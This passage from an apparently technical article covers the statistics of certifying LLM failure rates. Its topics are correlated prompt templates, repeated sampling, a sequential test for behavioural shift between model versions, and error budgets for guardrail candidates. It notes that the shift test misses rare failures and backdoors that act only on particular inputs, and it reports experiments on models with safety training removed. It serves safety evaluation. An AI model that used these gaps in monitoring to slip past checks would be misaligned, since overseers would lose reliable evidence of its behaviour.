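An alternative is to audit a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in AI compilers, did this for a first screening of bug reports. Reviewers checked 600 excluded reports and found 4 that the screening should have kept. They estimated 45 such reports in total, with a 95% interval of 14 to 111, so the screening had kept an estimated 70% to 95% of the relevant reports. The audit doesn't depend on failures collected elsewhere, but it saves no labels when certifying a threshold of 0.1%, which still requires at least 2,995 clean labels.

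### Prompts from shared templates

Evaluators often write a limited number of templates and fill in the details at random. If one variant of a template leads to a failure, other variants are more likely to do so as well. With m variants per template and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of two variants, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For 100 templates with 30 variants each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 6.8, so the 3,000 queries give about as much information as 440 independent ones. Adding more variants per template hardly helps, because the effective number of queries cannot exceed 100/0.2, or 500. If none of the 3,000 queries fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.7%, compared with 0.1% if the queries were independent.

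When a run has no failures, the correlation between variants of the same template isn't enough to determine how much evidence the queries provide. For example, two models can both have a failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.2. One fails on a fifth of the variants of about 5% of templates and never fails on the rest, so 3,000 queries without a failure are worth about 490 independent ones. The other always fails on 0.2% of templates and fails 0.8% of the time on the rest, so the same result is worth about 2,400. The evaluator also can't estimate the correlation from a run without failures.

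The safe approach is to count templates. An evaluator who draws a new template for every query has independent draws again, and 299 clean queries are enough for a threshold of 1%. If templates are easy to run but hard to write, the evaluator can test 30 variants of each and count the template as failed if any variant fails. This makes the test stricter, but the evaluator still needs 299 clean templates.

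Correlation within templates matters only if the 100 templates represent a larger population. If the certificate covers exactly these templates in equal proportions, each template is a stratum. The 30 random variants per template then form a proportional stratified sample, and 3,000 clean queries are as good as 3,000 independent draws.

The software that runs the test can also create dependence. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require every tool that a *Lumos* program calls, like every judge, to keep no memory between runs and to behave the same way throughout the test. Every run starts from the same program state with new random numbers. If a tool kept memory between runs, an agent might find a file left by an earlier run. If a hosted model were updated halfway through the test, its behaviour would no longer be fixed. Steps within a run, such as the turns of a conversation, can depend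 on each other because the whole run counts as one observation.

### Many samples from few prompts

Repeating the same prompts is an extreme case of using shared templates. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 safety prompts 100 times each at temperature 0, producing 9,000 outputs per model. The next table compares this design with one that uses 9,000 different prompts, assuming no failures in either.

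| Upper bound at 95% confidence on | 9,000 prompts, one output each | 90 prompts, 100 outputs each |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate over the whole distribution | 0.033% | 3.3% |
| The average failure rate on the tested prompts | 0.033% | 0.033% |
| The failure rate on every tested prompt at once | no useful bound | 7.2% |

The first design is a hundred times better for a certificate about a prompt distribution. The second is better for a short list of critical prompts that users will send repeatedly, but the bound covers only their exact wording. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) collected 168,700 answers to each of two nearly identical questions about the statistician R. A. Fisher. The model answered "Yes" 87% of the time to one and 95% to the other.

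Broadwater argues that testing each prompt only a few times hides differences between models. With three outputs per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989. With 100 outputs per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. But an average over three outputs per prompt estimates the same quantity as an average over 100. The labels from the 100-output test imply a score of about 0.88 for Gemma, more than six standard errors below 0.978, so more sampling alone can't explain the gap. The two tests probably differed in some other way.

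Running each prompt more times reveals more of the prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 97% chance of passing all of 3 runs, but only a 37% chance of passing all of 100.

The definition of a failure also strongly affected the comparison. When Broadwater counted only harmful outputs, Gemma's failure rate was 4.2 times that of GPT-OSS. Also counting answers without an explicit refusal raised the ratio to 11.4, and adding incoherent answers lowered it to 2.5. Repeated sampling doesn't remove judge errors. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), which covers choosing prompts for repeated tests, notes that these errors affect both the initial labels and the later ones.

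### When the model changes

A certificate applies to one version of a model. After an update, the evaluator may want to check whether the old certificate still holds without repeating the whole test.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a sequential test for changes in behaviour. It sends each prompt to both versions and gives the outputs scores between 0 and 1, b for the old version and b′ for the new one. A small neural network φ learns from earlier results to tell the versions apart, then bets on the next scores. The wealth starts at 1 and changes as follows:

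$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \varphi(b_t) - \varphi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The test reports a change once the wealth reaches 1/alpha. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable difference between the two score distributions. Richter and colleagues define this difference as the largest average gap in φ achievable with any network of the chosen type. If this difference is at most ε, the numerator is at most 1 + ε on average, which is no larger than e<sup>ε</sup>, so the wealth doesn't grow on average.

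In one experiment, researchers removed the safety training from three models and saved each model at ten stages of the process. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and larger changes took fewer prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. In another experiment, the tolerance was based on the effect of adding examples to the prompt, and the test distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model in nearly all runs after 100 prompts.

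These results concern changes that affect many outputs. With yes-or-no labels for rare failures, the test's wealth doesn't grow when both versions get the same label. Because φ always lies between -1/2 and 1/2, a disagreement can at most double the wealth, so reaching 20 takes at least five disagreements. Suppose the old version never fails and the new one fails 0.3% of the time, three times a threshold of 0.1%. The new version has only an 18% chance of failing five or more times in 1,000 prompts, so a test of that length would usually miss the change.

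A positive tolerance makes the test even less sensitive. To allow for different sampling settings, Richter and colleagues used a tolerance (ε) of 0.0038 in their toxicity test. With yes-or-no labels, a test with that tolerance would accept any increase of up to 0.38 percentage points in the failure rate. The right tolerance is also hard to determine, because their distance estimates for some altered models kept rising as the network received more data.

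A detected change is a good reason to suspend a certificate and test again, though the new version may be safer than the old one. Failing to detect a change doesn't show that the old certificate still holds. Richter and colleagues add that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on particular inputs.

An evaluator could instead certify the size of the change. If the old version fails on at most 0.05% of prompts, and the new one adds failures on at most another 0.05%, the new failure rate is at most 0.1%. But showing that the new version adds so few failures takes 5,990 prompts without an added failure, twice as many as certifying the 0.1% rate directly.

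### Error budgets for versions and properties

If a developer tests 20 versions whose failure rates all equal the threshold, and each test has an alpha of 5%, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A developer who releases whichever version passes therefore needs a stricter test, just as repeated looks at one test require. For a threshold of 0.1%, dividing alpha by 20 raises the number of queries each version must answer without a failure from 2,995 to 5,989.

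If the number of versions is unknown, the evaluator can give version j an error level of 6·alpha/(π²j²). These levels never add up to more than alpha, however many versions follow. The clean run must then be 3,492 queries long for the first version, 8,095 for the tenth and 12,698 for the hundredth.

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) divide the error level in this way among candidate instructions for a model that filters out attacks. They compute a Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of attacks each candidate misses, then choose the certified candidate that blocks the fewest harmless requests. With 30 candidates, a threshold of 1% and a total error of 5%, a candidate that misses no attacks must be tested on 637 of them to be certified, compared with 299 if it were the only candidate. All candidates can be tested on the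 same labelled attacks.

This correction isn't enough if the developer uses the results to write the next candidate, because later candidates may be tailored to the test set. Jawad and colleagues handle this case by limiting what the developer learns. A program first calculates a bound from separate training data. If that bound is more conservative than the one from the test set, the program reveals only that the check succeeded. Otherwise it releases a rounded result and uses part of a limited budget. Drawing new test prompts for each version avoids the problem and is simpler when prompts and labels are cheap.

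As with a verdict that has to hold for several mixes of prompts, a single certificate stating that ten failure rates are all below 1% doesn't require dividing alpha among the tests. All ten tests can use the same 299 outputs, each at the full 5% level. But if the evaluator issues a separate certificate for each property that passes and wants 95% confidence that all of them are correct, dividing alpha by ten raises the length of each clean run to 528 outputs.
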